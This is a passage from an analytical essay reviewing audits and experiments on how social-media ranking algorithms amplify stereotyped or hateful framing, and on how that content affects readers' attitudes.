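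Haroon and colleagues conclude that YouTube's algorithm may lean right. A team at New York University Abu Dhabi found that it leaned left, according to PsyPost's *TikTok's algorithm exhibited pro-Republican bias during 2024 presidential race, study finds*. The same team then ran 323 accounts on TikTok during the 2024 election and found that its algorithm favored Republicans. Two careful audits of one platform can produce different results because they used different histories, labels or dates, so a single audit is weak evidence of a platform's general tendency.

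### Users who don't follow every recommendation

Haroon and colleagues used accounts that always followed the next recommendation, and they acknowledge that real users may not. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this difference can change the result completely. They wanted to explain why audits with bots found that recommendations lead to extreme videos, while studies of real browsing found that people mostly reach such videos by other routes.

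The model has 600 users, spread from far left to far right, and 600 items on five topics. The far-left and far-right topics appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. A collaborative filter offers each user 20 items at a time, based on what the ten most similar users consumed.

In the first simulation, new users pick from the 20 items at random, much as a simple bot might. The system recommends more and more far-left and far-right items to them, whatever they start with. For users who start with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. Far-right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so by the end these users get about a third more far-right items than random recommendations would give them.

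In the second simulation, users are more likely to pick items that suit them. Those who start in the centre rarely get far-right recommendations, because neither they nor the users they resemble choose such items. On average, the system "deamplifies" extreme topics, meaning that users consume less of them than they would if they picked from the whole catalogue by taste. Under this unusual baseline, the system counts as deamplifying far-right topics even though it still recommends them to users with far-right tastes, because it gives those users less than they want.

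The model shows that the two kinds of study can both be right. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare it to an existence proof, since they tried only one set of parameters. They stress that the result depends on how niche a topic is, not how extreme, so it would apply equally to videos about Japanese carpentry. The objection therefore has less force for polite stereotypes, which needn't be niche. Half the parents in the hotel town might watch a video about the walk to school, including many who would never watch a neo-Nazi video.

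Another reply is that the model's users choose from a list, whereas on TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts the next video plays automatically. Viewers see at least its opening before they can reject it, so a stereotype conveyed in the first two seconds has already reached them. Haroon and colleagues make a related point about ordinary YouTube, where they say 70% of viewing comes from recommendations. But viewers can still swipe a video away, and the app can learn from that. Autoplay therefore makes a test account's first few videos more realistic, but it doesn't justify assuming that a real user would watch the next 400 in the same way.

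Some researchers try to make their test accounts more selective about which videos they engage with. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, a model uses information about each video, such as its description and transcript, to predict how a user with a given interest and political stance would react. The results therefore depend on how well the model imitates such a user. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) criticises simulated behaviour as often very artificial. It also found that TikTok audits reproduce poorly and that their findings soon become outdated.

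### Ten phones in Dublin

For *Recommending Toxicity* (Baker, Ging and Andreasen, 2024), researchers at Dublin City University set up ten accounts on ten blank smartphones, five for TikTok and five for YouTube Shorts, and had people watch the short-video feeds. On each platform, two accounts posed as boys aged 16 and 18 who looked for things like gym videos, sport and video games. Two more, posing as boys of the same ages, looked for the "manosphere", a loose network of anti-feminist influencers such as Andrew Tate. The fifth was a blank control that didn't look for anything in particular. The team recorded and hand-coded just over 29 hours of video.

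| Accounts | Toxic share, TikTok | Toxic share, YouTube Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Gym, sport and games | 36.6% | 51.6% |
| Manosphere | 32.5% | 71.4% |

"Toxic" here covers everything the team coded except generic videos by known influencers. The label isn't based on a toxicity score, so a calm lecture on women's natural role could count.

The accounts posing as boys interested in sport and games also received plenty of this material. On TikTok, they were shown manosphere videos within 9 and 15 minutes, sooner than the accounts that sought them out, which took 10 and 25 minutes. There was only one account of each age and type, so these times may reflect chance as much as the boys' ages or interests. The four-point gap between the TikTok groups could easily be chance too. The 20-point gap on YouTube Shorts is harder to attribute to chance, though each group had only two accounts.

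The blank accounts should show how much of this YouTube and TikTok would have recommended to anyone. But the study's summary gives no figures for them, and its averages appear to leave them out, since the 61.5% it reports for YouTube Shorts is exactly midway between the two groups' figures in the table. Without that baseline, a reader can't tell how much of the 51.6% came from an interest in sport and games.

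According to the summary, the amount of manosphere content also rose quickly once an account had watched some. By the last round, after about 400 videos, 76% of recommendations on TikTok and 78% on YouTube Shorts were toxic or problematic. This is good evidence that the feeds responded to what the accounts watched. A boy who swiped past the first Andrew Tate video might have been shown very different videos by the third hour.

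### Antisemitism on Instagram

Advocacy groups and a journalist ran several tests of Instagram in 2026. In March, Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Engineered Exposure* (2026) documented 100 inflammatory posts that Instagram had recommended over 96 hours. This count shows that the platform recommends such posts, but calculating their share would require the total number of posts the researchers saw.

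The group's next study, *Algorithmic Escalation* (Marks, 2026), came closer to an audit. In May, Marks used two new accounts, one following mainstream wellness creators and the other mainstream fitness creators, for three 45-minute sessions each. Marks graded videos from level 0 (ordinary self-improvement) to level 4 (explicit antisemitism), with level 3 for coded antisemitism. Coded or explicit antisemitism appeared in 32.2% of the 59 videos recorded on the wellness account and 24% of the 71 recorded on the fitness account.

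These percentages may be far too high as estimates of what the accounts saw. The researchers recorded no videos from the fitness account's first session, although 45 minutes of scrolling through Instagram must have shown some. They evidently recorded only some of what appeared, and if they left out mostly ordinary videos, the antisemitic share of the whole feed was much smaller.

From level 1 upwards, the researchers didn't like, share, save or comment on anything, but they recorded links to the content. If they lingered on a video to classify it or copied its link through the app, Instagram may have detected it. Stub reported in *Instagram pushes mainstream wellness users toward antisemitic content, watchdog says* that the group called its study exploratory and not statistically valid. The group also chose wellness and fitness because they are close to conspiracy theories, so the results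 don't describe Instagram in general.

In November, the Nexus Project, a research group on antisemitism, published *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026), which reported the test that drew the most attention. A researcher created an account, followed only Instagram's own account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. The first was an AI-generated scene of Jews worshipping the Antichrist. Within an hour, Instagram had recommended 15 videos, and the researcher judged 14 of them antisemitic, according to The Christian Century's *Instagram is rife with antisemitic content, report says*. Nine came from verified accounts.

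In *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*, Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote that Nexus reported antisemitic content filling nearly the whole feed after a researcher spent an hour watching antisemitic videos. Nexus had started several accounts, she wrote, but the figure of 14 out of 15 recommendations comes from only one. All 15 recommendations responded to the same hour of viewing, so they are one run of the experiment, not 15 independent results.

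Harrison Dupré then repeated the test for the news site Futurism, searching for "synagogue", "Jewish people", "rabbi" and "Judaism" (*I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms*, 2026). The first results mixed celebrations of Jewish culture with hateful memes and conspiracy theories. She tapped on some of the hateful posts and looked through the accounts that had posted them, but didn't like or follow anything. Antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in her home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. When she ran the same searches again, almost all the results were bigoted or conspiratorial.

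The repeated searches are the most informative part, because the account and the search terms stayed the same while the account's history changed. They suggest that Instagram had personalised her search results after very little activity. A second account that ran the same searches but tapped only on the travel and culture posts would have made this much clearer. Searches for "cathedral" or "mosque" could have shown whether Instagram treats Jewish terms differently from other religious ones.

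Meta replied that creating an account to engage with certain content is "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". That objection is reasonable if the tests are used to estimate what most people see. It is weaker against the first search, because a schoolchild might well look up "synagogue", and someone shown a bizarre video about Jews might well tap on it out of curiosity.

Meta had also told Harrison Dupré that the Nexus report contained factual inaccuracies, and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had stayed consistent since 2025. But Meta's figure covers only violations of its own rules, so posts that the rules allow, or that Meta wrongly judges to comply, wouldn't raise it. The average across billions of views could also be low even if a few users' feeds were full of such posts.

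### What is left for stereotyped framing

These audits were mostly designed to find extremism, misogyny or antisemitism, and their categories mix openly hostile framings with subtler ones. The table sorts some of what they counted, but only approximately, because one-line descriptions don't convey a video's tone.

| Audit | Closer to open hate | Closer to stereotyped framing | Count of framing alone |
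|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2023 | Channels labelled white identitarian | Unknown, because the labels apply to whole channels | None |
| Dublin, 2024 | Talk of a "trans cult" | Women as "hardwired" to nurture, or always seeking to marry up | None |
| Instagram, May 2026 | Hitler speeches in translation, blood libels | Kosher rules as an elite's secret health knowledge | At most 18 of 130 recorded videos |
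| Instagram, November 2026 | Jews worshipping the Antichrist | "Why were Jews kicked out of 109 countries?" posed as a debate question | None |

The figure of 18 videos is an upper limit calculated from Marks's percentages for coded and explicit antisemitism. Even these videos aren't much like the school-run post. Some creators used implicit hate speech, replacing the word "Jews" with an emoji or playing the Jewish folk song "Hava Nagila" over a conspiracy video, so that viewers would understand an accusation that moderation software might miss. The person who wrote the school-run post, by contrast, may sincerely wish the asylum seekers well.

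The Dublin study probably contains the most evidence on stereotyped framing, since an influencer can say politely that men are made to provide and women to stay at home. But the common talking points it found also included claims that hard work pays off and that self-discipline is good for mental health. The summary doesn't give a separate share for each, so a reader can't tell how much of the 51.6% tied women to a fixed role and how much was motivational advice.

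Researchers could recover some of this evidence without creating new accounts. Haroon and colleagues have published their recorded recommendations, and Marks links to the videos he archived. Coders who don't know which account received a video could label a sample for stereotyped framing, using a codebook that distinguishes such framing from open hate. With the YouTube data, they could compare partisan accounts with centrist ones, although some of the videos will have disappeared since 2023.

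## Separating the effect of ranking from content, supply and user choice

A test account can show how a platform responds to a chosen history, but not how much of a real person's feed is due to the ranking, because the feed also depends on what other people post, whom the person follows and what they open.

### From 10% to 18%

In the example of the hotel-town resident, 10% of the posts about asylum seekers in the whole pool were stereotyped, compared with 12% in her newest-first feed and 18% in her ranked feed. Her choice of accounts therefore added 2 percentage points and the recommender added another 6. If she opens 6% of the stereotyped posts she sees and 5% of the others, about 21% of the posts she opens will be stereotyped, so her clicking adds almost 3 points.

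The split depends on which step is counted first. Suppose that ranking the whole pool for her, regardless of whom she follows, would produce a feed with 13% stereotyped posts. Counting ranking first, it adds 3 points and following adds 5. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the ranker has more effect on a pool that already leans towards police news. The 6 points also combine the effects of reordering posts from accounts she follows and inserting posts from strangers, both of which the recommender does.

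Even an agreed split wouldn't settle who is responsible. The ranker learned what to promote partly from her clicks. She may follow the police-news account because the platform suggested it. And if ten residents copied the school-run post because it did well, engagement ranking contributed to the pool's 10%, even though their posts count as supply in the split.

Platforms' own statistics can mislead in the other direction. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) criticises estimates that recommenders generate 10 to 30% of a site's activity, because they simply count clicks on recommendations. A shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway. The resident might likewise have searched for the arrest report that her feed showed her.

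### When the subject changes and the framing doesn't

Suppose another resident's two feeds look like this:

| | Newest-first feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts about asylum seekers | 50 | 100 |
| Stereotyped posts about asylum seekers | 6 | 12 |
| Stereotyped share of posts about asylum seekers | 12% | 12% |

Ranking has doubled his exposure to stereotyped posts, but it has also doubled his exposure to posts about the language class and the burst pipe. The ranker promoted posts about the group regardless of their framing. To isolate the effect on framing, a researcher has to compare the stereotyped share of posts about the group in the two feeds, which is 12% in both.

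That share can still be misleading if the ranker favors one subject over others. Suppose the newest-first feed has 10 posts about crime, 4 of them stereotyped, and 40 other posts, 2 of them stereotyped. If the ranked feed has 40 crime posts and 60 others, with the same rate of stereotyping in each group, it will contain 16 + 3 = 19 stereotyped posts. The share rises from 12% to 19%, even though the ranker did not favor stereotyped posts over neutral ones on the same subject.

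Comparing only posts about the same event removes this effect, but it misses the harm done by the choice of subjects, as in the feed full of arrest reports. Researchers therefore need both comparisons. The share among all posts about the group describes how the feed portrays the group to a reader, and the share among posts about the same event shows whether the ranker responds to wording and emphasis.

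### Assigning people to feeds at random

Random assignment is the clearest way to measure the effect of ranking, since the people in each group differ only by chance. In the Indian experiment with 2 million random feeds, Kalra chose random posts as the baseline over a newest-first feed, which still reflects users' tastes through the accounts they follow. In the hotel example, this baseline is closer to the 10% than to the 12%.

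The design assumes that one person's feed doesn't affect another's. This was plausible on TipTop, where users typically don't follow each other, but less plausible on X. The design also assumes that people don't leave one group faster than the other. Users with random feeds who had seen a lot of toxic content were more likely to quit, though Kalra's checks suggest that this barely affected the estimates.

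Some of the 27% fall in toxic posts may come from a change in the subjects people saw. The count covered only political posts, and random delivery also changed how many religious and romantic posts appeared.

Such experiments need a platform's cooperation and cost it money. TipTop lost about one rupee of advertising revenue for every 2.5 fewer toxic posts its users saw. The experiments also raise a problem of consent. Kalra's users had agreed only to the platform's terms of service. This avoided the bias of studying volunteers, but few of them can have expected to be in an experiment, especially one that showed some of them more toxic posts.

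### Accounts that replay a real person's history

Outsiders can make test accounts behave more like real users by giving them real viewing histories. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, started from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans. They selected 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four signed-in accounts watched the same 60 videos. The first account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the second followed the "up next" recommendations, the third chose random videos from the sidebar, and the fourth chose random videos from the home page.

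The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that replayed the person's choices. On a scale where 0 is the centre and the standard deviation is 0.08, the starting gap in the regression was 0.016 for random sidebar picks, 0.029 for "up next" and 0.047 for the home page. Each far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. When accounts in another test switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after roughly 30 videos, but a few remained on the home page after 90.

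Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommender has, if anything, a moderating role. That conclusion depends on an unusual baseline, the viewing histories of real users who saw recommendations while using YouTube. The experiment therefore compares blindly following recommendations with real users' behavior, which includes choosing among recommendations. It doesn't show what anyone would have watched without a recommender. In the hotel town, 18% of the posts opened by an account choosing at random from the ranked feed would be stereotyped, compared with 21% of those the resident opens. By this method, the recommender appears to moderate her reading, even though it raised the stereotyped share of her feed from 12% to 18%.

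The method also assumes that YouTube treats the copies as it treated the original people. The researchers replayed histories from 2021 and 2022 in early 2023, and halved the viewing times to fit months of use into two or three days. They scored whole channels instead of single videos, which would miss a polite stereotype on an otherwise ordinary local news channel. In total, the experiments used more than 150 Google accounts and an estimated 811,356 minutes of viewing, or about 560 days. Replaying someone's history also exposes their private habits to the researchers, and the accounts' views may add to the popularity of extremist channels.

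### Running the ranking again

With the ranking code and a set of collected posts, a researcher can change one part of the formula, rerun the ranking and see which posts move. In the earlier example with invented predictions, the school-run post scored 0.37 and the neutral report 0.17. Cutting the weight of a reply from 10 to 1 lowers the scores to 0.10 and 0.08. The school-run post's lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02, so nine tenths of it came from the extra weight on replies. Milli and colleagues' simulated timeline was a simple rerun of this kind.

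Rerunning the ranking offline takes little computation and exposes no one to a harmful feed. But it assumes that people's behaviour stays the same, and if a platform stopped rewarding replies, users would eventually post and click on different things. A rerun also requires the ranking model's predictions. X has released only a miniature model, so a researcher would have to train a substitute, which might rank stereotyped posts higher even if X's full model does not. The model's inputs, users' engagement histories, are also private.

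### Feeds that users donate

Users can supply such records themselves, as 463 volunteers did for the Twitter audit by Bouchaud and colleagues. Britain now has a permanent service for this, the Smart Data Donation Service. *Beyond access* (To, Hook and Galabo, 2026) describes it as a way for people to donate their digital data safely and for researchers to find and use it.

Donated feeds show what real people saw, including on uneventful days. They don't show what those people would have seen under a different ranking, so the researcher must also collect the posts that the ranker passed over. Volunteers may differ from other users, and a small sample will probably include few people with rare viewing habits. Only 1.12% of the viewing histories in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' larger sample were mostly far-right. If such users were equally rare on Twitter, a sample of 463 would include about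 five. Volunteers consent, but the friends whose posts appear in their feeds usually don't, so researchers should remove names and exclude private accounts.

### Pairs of posts that differ only in framing

The most direct test of framing is to publish two versions of a post and count how many people each one reaches. Törnberg used matched texts, and D'Ignazi and colleagues used ten articles about one event, but neither study varied how a post portrayed a social group.

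The neutral report and the school-run post differ in more than framing, because the school-run post also offers safety advice, which might interest parents whoever moved in. Adding versions about student nurses would control for that interest. The figures below are invented.

| Group in the post | Views, neutral version | Views, school-run version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum seekers | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1.80 |
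| Student nurses | 900 | 1,200 | 1.33 |

The safety advice raises views by a third when the post is about nurses. Dividing 1.80 by 1.33 gives 1.35, so linking the advice to asylum seekers raises views by a further 35%. This could be an underestimate, because confused residents might reply to the post about nurses to ask what the author meant, and those replies could increase its views.

The researchers would need to repeat the test with many accounts and events, because one popular reply can change how widely a post spreads. They would also be publishing stereotypes, and possibly false reports, to people who hadn't agreed to take part, so an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse. Researchers could instead use a private copy of a social network with volunteers who know it is an experiment, but they would then be testing their own ranker, not the platform's. They could also compare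 existing pairs of posts, such as two local papers' posts about the same council vote, though the papers would also differ in audience.

### The argument from supply and demand

All these designs assume that ranking is worth isolating, but some political scientists think researchers have paid it too much attention. In *Right-Wing YouTube*, Munger and Phillips (2022) propose a supply and demand explanation of politics on YouTube. Horta Ribeiro (2019) quotes an earlier version of their argument, which rejects the "Zombie Bite" theory, their name for the idea that the algorithm infects moderate viewers with far-right views. In their account, the audience for white nationalist videos already existed, but the available media didn't cater to it. When creators began making such videos, these viewers switched to something closer to what they already believed.

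In the hotel town, this would mean that some parents feared asylum seekers before anyone posted about the walk to school. Kalra's experiment offers some support. Users who had seen the most toxic posts reported spending more time on other apps after their feeds became random, so they evidently wanted something the random feed wasn't giving them.

Ranking can increase how many stereotyped posts people see even when they already want such posts. Munger and Phillips address whether YouTube changes people's views, whereas amplification concerns what people see. A ranker could raise the share of stereotyped posts in a user's feed from 12% to 18% without changing her views. Milli and colleagues compared two timelines for the same people at the same moment, so demand was identical, yet the engagement-ranked timeline was more hostile. Supply differed slightly because the ranked timeline could include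 tweets from accounts they didn't follow.

Demand is also hard to observe separately from ranking. Munger's *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024) treats audience measurement, such as counts of likes and views, as the key mechanism linking audiences to creators. On a ranked platform, a video's views depend partly on how often the recommender showed it. A creator who makes more of what got views is therefore responding to both viewers and the recommender, and can't easily separate their effects.

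The distinction affects the choice of remedy. In a project description for the *Social Data Research Fellowship*, Munger reasons that if ideologues supply most extremist videos, platforms should demote or ban them, but if profit-seekers do, platforms should stop paying for the videos. Stopping payment would not affect the school-run post, because its author earns nothing from it, and a ban would be a harsh response to a worried neighbour. Changing how widely the post is shown is more proportionate, which is a reason to find out what the ranking contributes.

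### What platforms have to give researchers

Most of these designs require platform data, and researchers have lost access to much of what they once used. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X withdrew its free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

The main legal route to platform data is now Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profits, can get data that is already public on the platform, and researchers at research institutions can also apply for non-public data, but a national regulator must vet them and their project. Projects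 must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to the right to non-discrimination, so a study of stereotyped framing could plausibly qualify.

Non-public data could include the records needed to explain the differences between the 10%, 12% and 18% figures: the candidate pool, the ranking scores and what each user saw. Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' tests on their own users, some of which may already compare ranked and unranked feeds. But the article provides access to data and doesn't obviously let a researcher order a new experiment. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if the data doesn't exist.

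The route opened in late October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk on 16 September in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators had not yet approved any. Weller also described the catalogues in which platforms list their available data as highly superficial.

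In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their application for TikTok data about the 2024 Romanian election was rejected after failing five of the seven criteria. They couldn't prove that they worked at universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator, which decides on requests to TikTok. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start. A small charity is unlikely to have such staff, and it couldn't apply for non-public data unless it qualified as a research institution.

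Researchers are closer to getting access to public data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had not provided adequate access. It fined X that December for breaching the Digital Services Act, and in July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to scrape it. X has until mid-January 2027 to do this. The board of national regulators judged the overall plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures.

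### A study that could measure it

If X keeps to the plan, a university team in the EU could measure how much ranking amplifies stereotyped framing without waiting for non-public data. The team would recruit 1,000 volunteers who use X, with quotas for age, gender, region and politics. With their consent, software would record each person's ranked feed and, at the same moment, collect the newest posts from the accounts that person follows. The main comparison would cover only posts from followed accounts, and the team would report posts from other accounts separately.

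From each feed, the team would keep 20 posts per person about asylum seekers, found with a search that also picks up indirect references. If 5% of the posts in a newest-first feed are about asylum seekers, the team would need to collect about 400 posts per person to find 20. The two feeds would yield 40,000 posts. Having five people rate each post would take 200,000 judgements, so a language model would label them all and people would check 1,000 from each feed. The raters would come from different political camps and include people who have sought asylum, and none of them would know which feed a post came from. They would record whether a post asserts, reports, rejects or jokes about a stereotype.

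The main estimate would be the stereotyped share in the ranked feed minus the share in the newest-first feed. The team would publish this plan before collecting data and report how many posts about asylum seekers each feed contained, so readers could distinguish differences in subject from differences in framing.

Posts in one person's feed resemble each other, so 20,000 posts per feed might carry only as much information as 7,000 independent ones. If the true shares are 12% and 18%, the standard error of the difference is then:

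√(0.12 × 0.88 / 7,000 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 7,000) ≈ 0.006

With perfect labels, the 95% margin of error on the 6-point difference would be about ±1.2 percentage points. The weak detector from the earlier example finds half of the stereotyped posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Correcting for its errors would widen the margin to about ±2.4 points, and allowing for uncertainty in the error rates would widen it slightly more. The study would therefore easily detect a 6-point effect but could miss a 2-point one.

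Comparing posts about the same event would be harder. If only a tenth of the posts had a counterpart in the other feed, the margin of error would grow to almost 4 points, even with perfect labels. The team would need about ten times as many volunteers, or the platform's own logs, to restore the original precision.

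## What seeing more stereotyped content does to readers

The study just described would measure exposure, but not how the extra stereotyped posts make a resident feel while she scrolls, or what she believes and does a month later. A post can briefly annoy someone with no lasting effect, and a long run of unremarkable posts could change someone's mind even if none of them was annoying.

Milli and colleagues asked participants how tweets made them feel about their political opponents, which is a momentary reaction. Other researchers have measured how people respond when their feeds contain more or less partisan hostility, when image results show different proportions of men and women, and when news reports use different metaphors for migrants.

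### Ten days of reordered feeds on X

During the 2024 US election campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the "For You" feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. They reported the study in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

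The researchers looked for eight attitudes they considered harmful to democracy, such as dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence, and scepticism about facts that favour the other side. A language model, GPT-3.5, gave each political post one point for every attitude it expressed. Posts with four or more points counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention. The school-run post mentions no party and might get one point, for distrust of people in general. The software would therefore not have acted on it.

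For the first three days, all participants saw their feeds in X's original order. Over the next seven days, the researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own randomly assigned control group. In one, with 727 people, the software moved each hostile post down by its position times its score times ten, so a post in fifth place with a score of 4 dropped 200 places. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted an extra hostile post about every 30 posts. The researchers had no access to X's candidate pool, so they took these posts from the recent feeds of other participants with the same politics, choosing at random from the 100 highest-scoring posts.

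Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first experiment and rose by 23% in the second. Participants rated their feelings from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed, and rated the other party again the day after the experiment ended. The table shows the differences from the control groups.

| Feeling | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, while browsing | +3.24 | −2.56 |
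| Warmth towards the other party, a day after the end | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger, while browsing | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, while browsing | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The final survey also asked how often people had felt various emotions while reading social media that week. The answers didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the anger seems to have been short-lived. The change in warmth was still there a day later, but the study didn't survey anyone after that, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

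Two points out of 100 is a small change. Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of growth in Americans' dislike of the other party, which makes it sound larger. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the 2.11-point gain.

Demoting and promoting hostile posts had effects of about the same size, although demotion changed exposure much more. By a rough calculation from the averages, participants normally saw about 17 hostile posts a day. Demotion kept people from seeing about 15 of these, while promotion added about four. The added posts were among the most hostile available, which may explain why so few had a similar effect, but the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could differ a good deal.

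Neither change had a significant effect on time spent on X, likes, reposts or replies. Participants engaged more with political posts than with the rest of the feed, but no more with hostile posts than with moderate political ones. A ranker that rewards engagement could therefore promote hostile posts simply because they are political.

### Reordering a feed without the platform's help

Piccardi and colleagues did this without X's cooperation by having participants install a browser extension, a small program that can change what a web page receives and displays. When someone opens X in a browser, X's server sends the page a batch of about 35 posts. The extension intercepts the batch before it appears and forwards it to the researchers' server, where a small classifier picks out the political posts, the language model scores them, and the software changes the order. The extension then passes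 the new batch to the page. The researchers' server keeps the demoted posts and puts them back if the user scrolls far enough.

The detour adds about three seconds when the feed first loads. The control groups' feeds took the same detour and came back in their original order, so the delay can't explain the results. About three quarters of participants said the extension made no difference to their experience.

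The method works only in desktop browsers. On one of the two recruitment sites, 4,293 people started the screening, but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X. The others dropped out mostly because they were on phones or unsupported browsers.

Researchers could use the same tool for stereotypes by giving the language model a different codebook and asking participants about asylum seekers instead of the other party. But they would have trouble finding enough posts to move. If 1% of a feed is about asylum seekers and 18% of those posts are stereotyped, someone who sees 158 posts a day, the average in this study, would see about two stereotyped posts a week. Researchers would have to recruit people who see far more posts about the group, such as residents of a town like the one with the hotel, or run the experiment for months.

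### Image search and beliefs about jobs

Experiments with image search address stereotyping more directly. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans mock pages of Google image results for four little-known jobs: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary. Each page showed either nine men for every woman, roughly the proportion Google returned for the word "person" in Turkey, or equal numbers of men and women, roughly the proportion it returned in Iceland. Participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, before and after seeing the page. They then chose between photographs of a male and a female applicant.

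Participants named a woman as the more likely worker in 58% of answers after seeing gender-balanced pages, compared with 31% after seeing male-dominated ones. The paper's test statistics imply that they picked the female applicant about 64% of the time after balanced pages and 39% after male-dominated ones. These effects are large for exposure to a single screenshot.

Most of the change, however, came from the balanced pages. Participants had mostly assumed a man already, and the male-dominated pages didn't significantly change that. The experiment is better evidence that balanced results weaken a stereotype than that skewed results create one. In a follow-up with 137 people, male-dominated pages did strengthen the assumption, and pages with 70% women had the opposite effect. A second follow-up with 128 people repeated this result and found the same pattern in hiring choices. The same team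 ran all three experiments, and every participant answered straight after seeing the pages. People also know nothing about perukers (wig makers), so participants had little to go on except the pictures. A resident who has argued about asylum seekers for years would probably change their views less.

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) split 423 Americans into three groups. In two of the groups, each person looked up 22 familiar occupations. One of these groups searched Google Images and uploaded a picture for each occupation, while the other searched Google News and uploaded a written description. The third, a control group, looked up unrelated things like apples and guitars. Everyone then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

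The researchers measured how far the ratings were from 0 in either direction. Ratings in the image group were 0.06 further from 0 than those in the text and control groups, which didn't differ from each other. This effect was much smaller than the one for the unfamiliar jobs, and it varied by job. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group. The study repeated an earlier one by the same team, with a control group added.

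Participants also took a timed sorting test of how readily they linked men with science and women with the liberal arts. Three days later, only the image group still showed a stronger link than the control group. This is rare evidence of an effect that lasts beyond the session, but Guilbeault and colleagues treat it as suggestive because scores on such tests are less stable than people's stated beliefs.

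Studies of image search have similar findings. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites an experiment by Kay (2015) in which image results shifted people's estimates of the gender mix in various jobs by about 7%. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that women appeared younger than men in 1.4 million online images and videos, especially in high-status occupations.

These experiments are relevant to feeds because participants responded to the mix of pictures, and each picture, like an accurate arrest report, was harmless on its own. But a results page shows the whole mix at once, while the resident's eight arrest reports might reach her over several weeks, among hundreds of posts about other things.

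### Metaphors that persuade and metaphors that backfire

Experiments on wording have produced less consistent results. *How Dehumanization Influences Attitudes Towards Immigrants* (Utych, 2018) found that dehumanising language made Americans' attitudes to immigration more negative, apparently by increasing anger and disgust. The dehumanising text described illegal immigration as a disease and a poison plaguing the body of the nation. The comparison text was also negative but literal, so the metaphor had an effect beyond that of the negative message.

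Hart (2021), in *Animals vs. Armies*, expected a similar result in Britain. Each of 170 people read one of three versions of a short news report. In one, a "plague" of immigrants was "swarming" and "crawling" into the country. In another, an "army" was "invading". In the literal version, a "line" of immigrants was "coming into" the country. Readers then rated their agreement, from 1 to 9, with eight statements, such as that immigrants are often hostile and that they should be quarantined on arrival. Agreement averaged 4.09 after the metaphors and 4.53 after the literal text, so the metaphors seemed to make readers more sympathetic.

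This result is weaker than its reputation suggests. Hart counted any p-value below 0.10 as significant, and the result meets that threshold only on a one-sided test. Such a test is appropriate when the researcher has predicted the direction of the effect, but Hart had predicted the opposite direction. On a two-sided test, which counts gaps in either direction, a gap this large would appear about one time in six even if the metaphors had no effect. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of a backlash, though it is decent evidence that the metaphors did not strongly persuade these readers.

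Mendelsohn and Budak review further experiments, whose results are just as mixed. In one, water metaphors increased support for a border wall. In another, animal and vermin metaphors increased support for privately run detention centres among people prejudiced against Latinos, but made Republicans more opposed to the centres. Metaphors that likened refugees to criminals pushed right-wing populist voters away from right-wing positions on immigration. *When Figurative Frames Decrease Political Persuasion* (2021) also reports that voters vary in how they respond to figurative anti-immigration rhetoric, based on two experiments with about 400 people each.

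### Why a polite framing might persuade better

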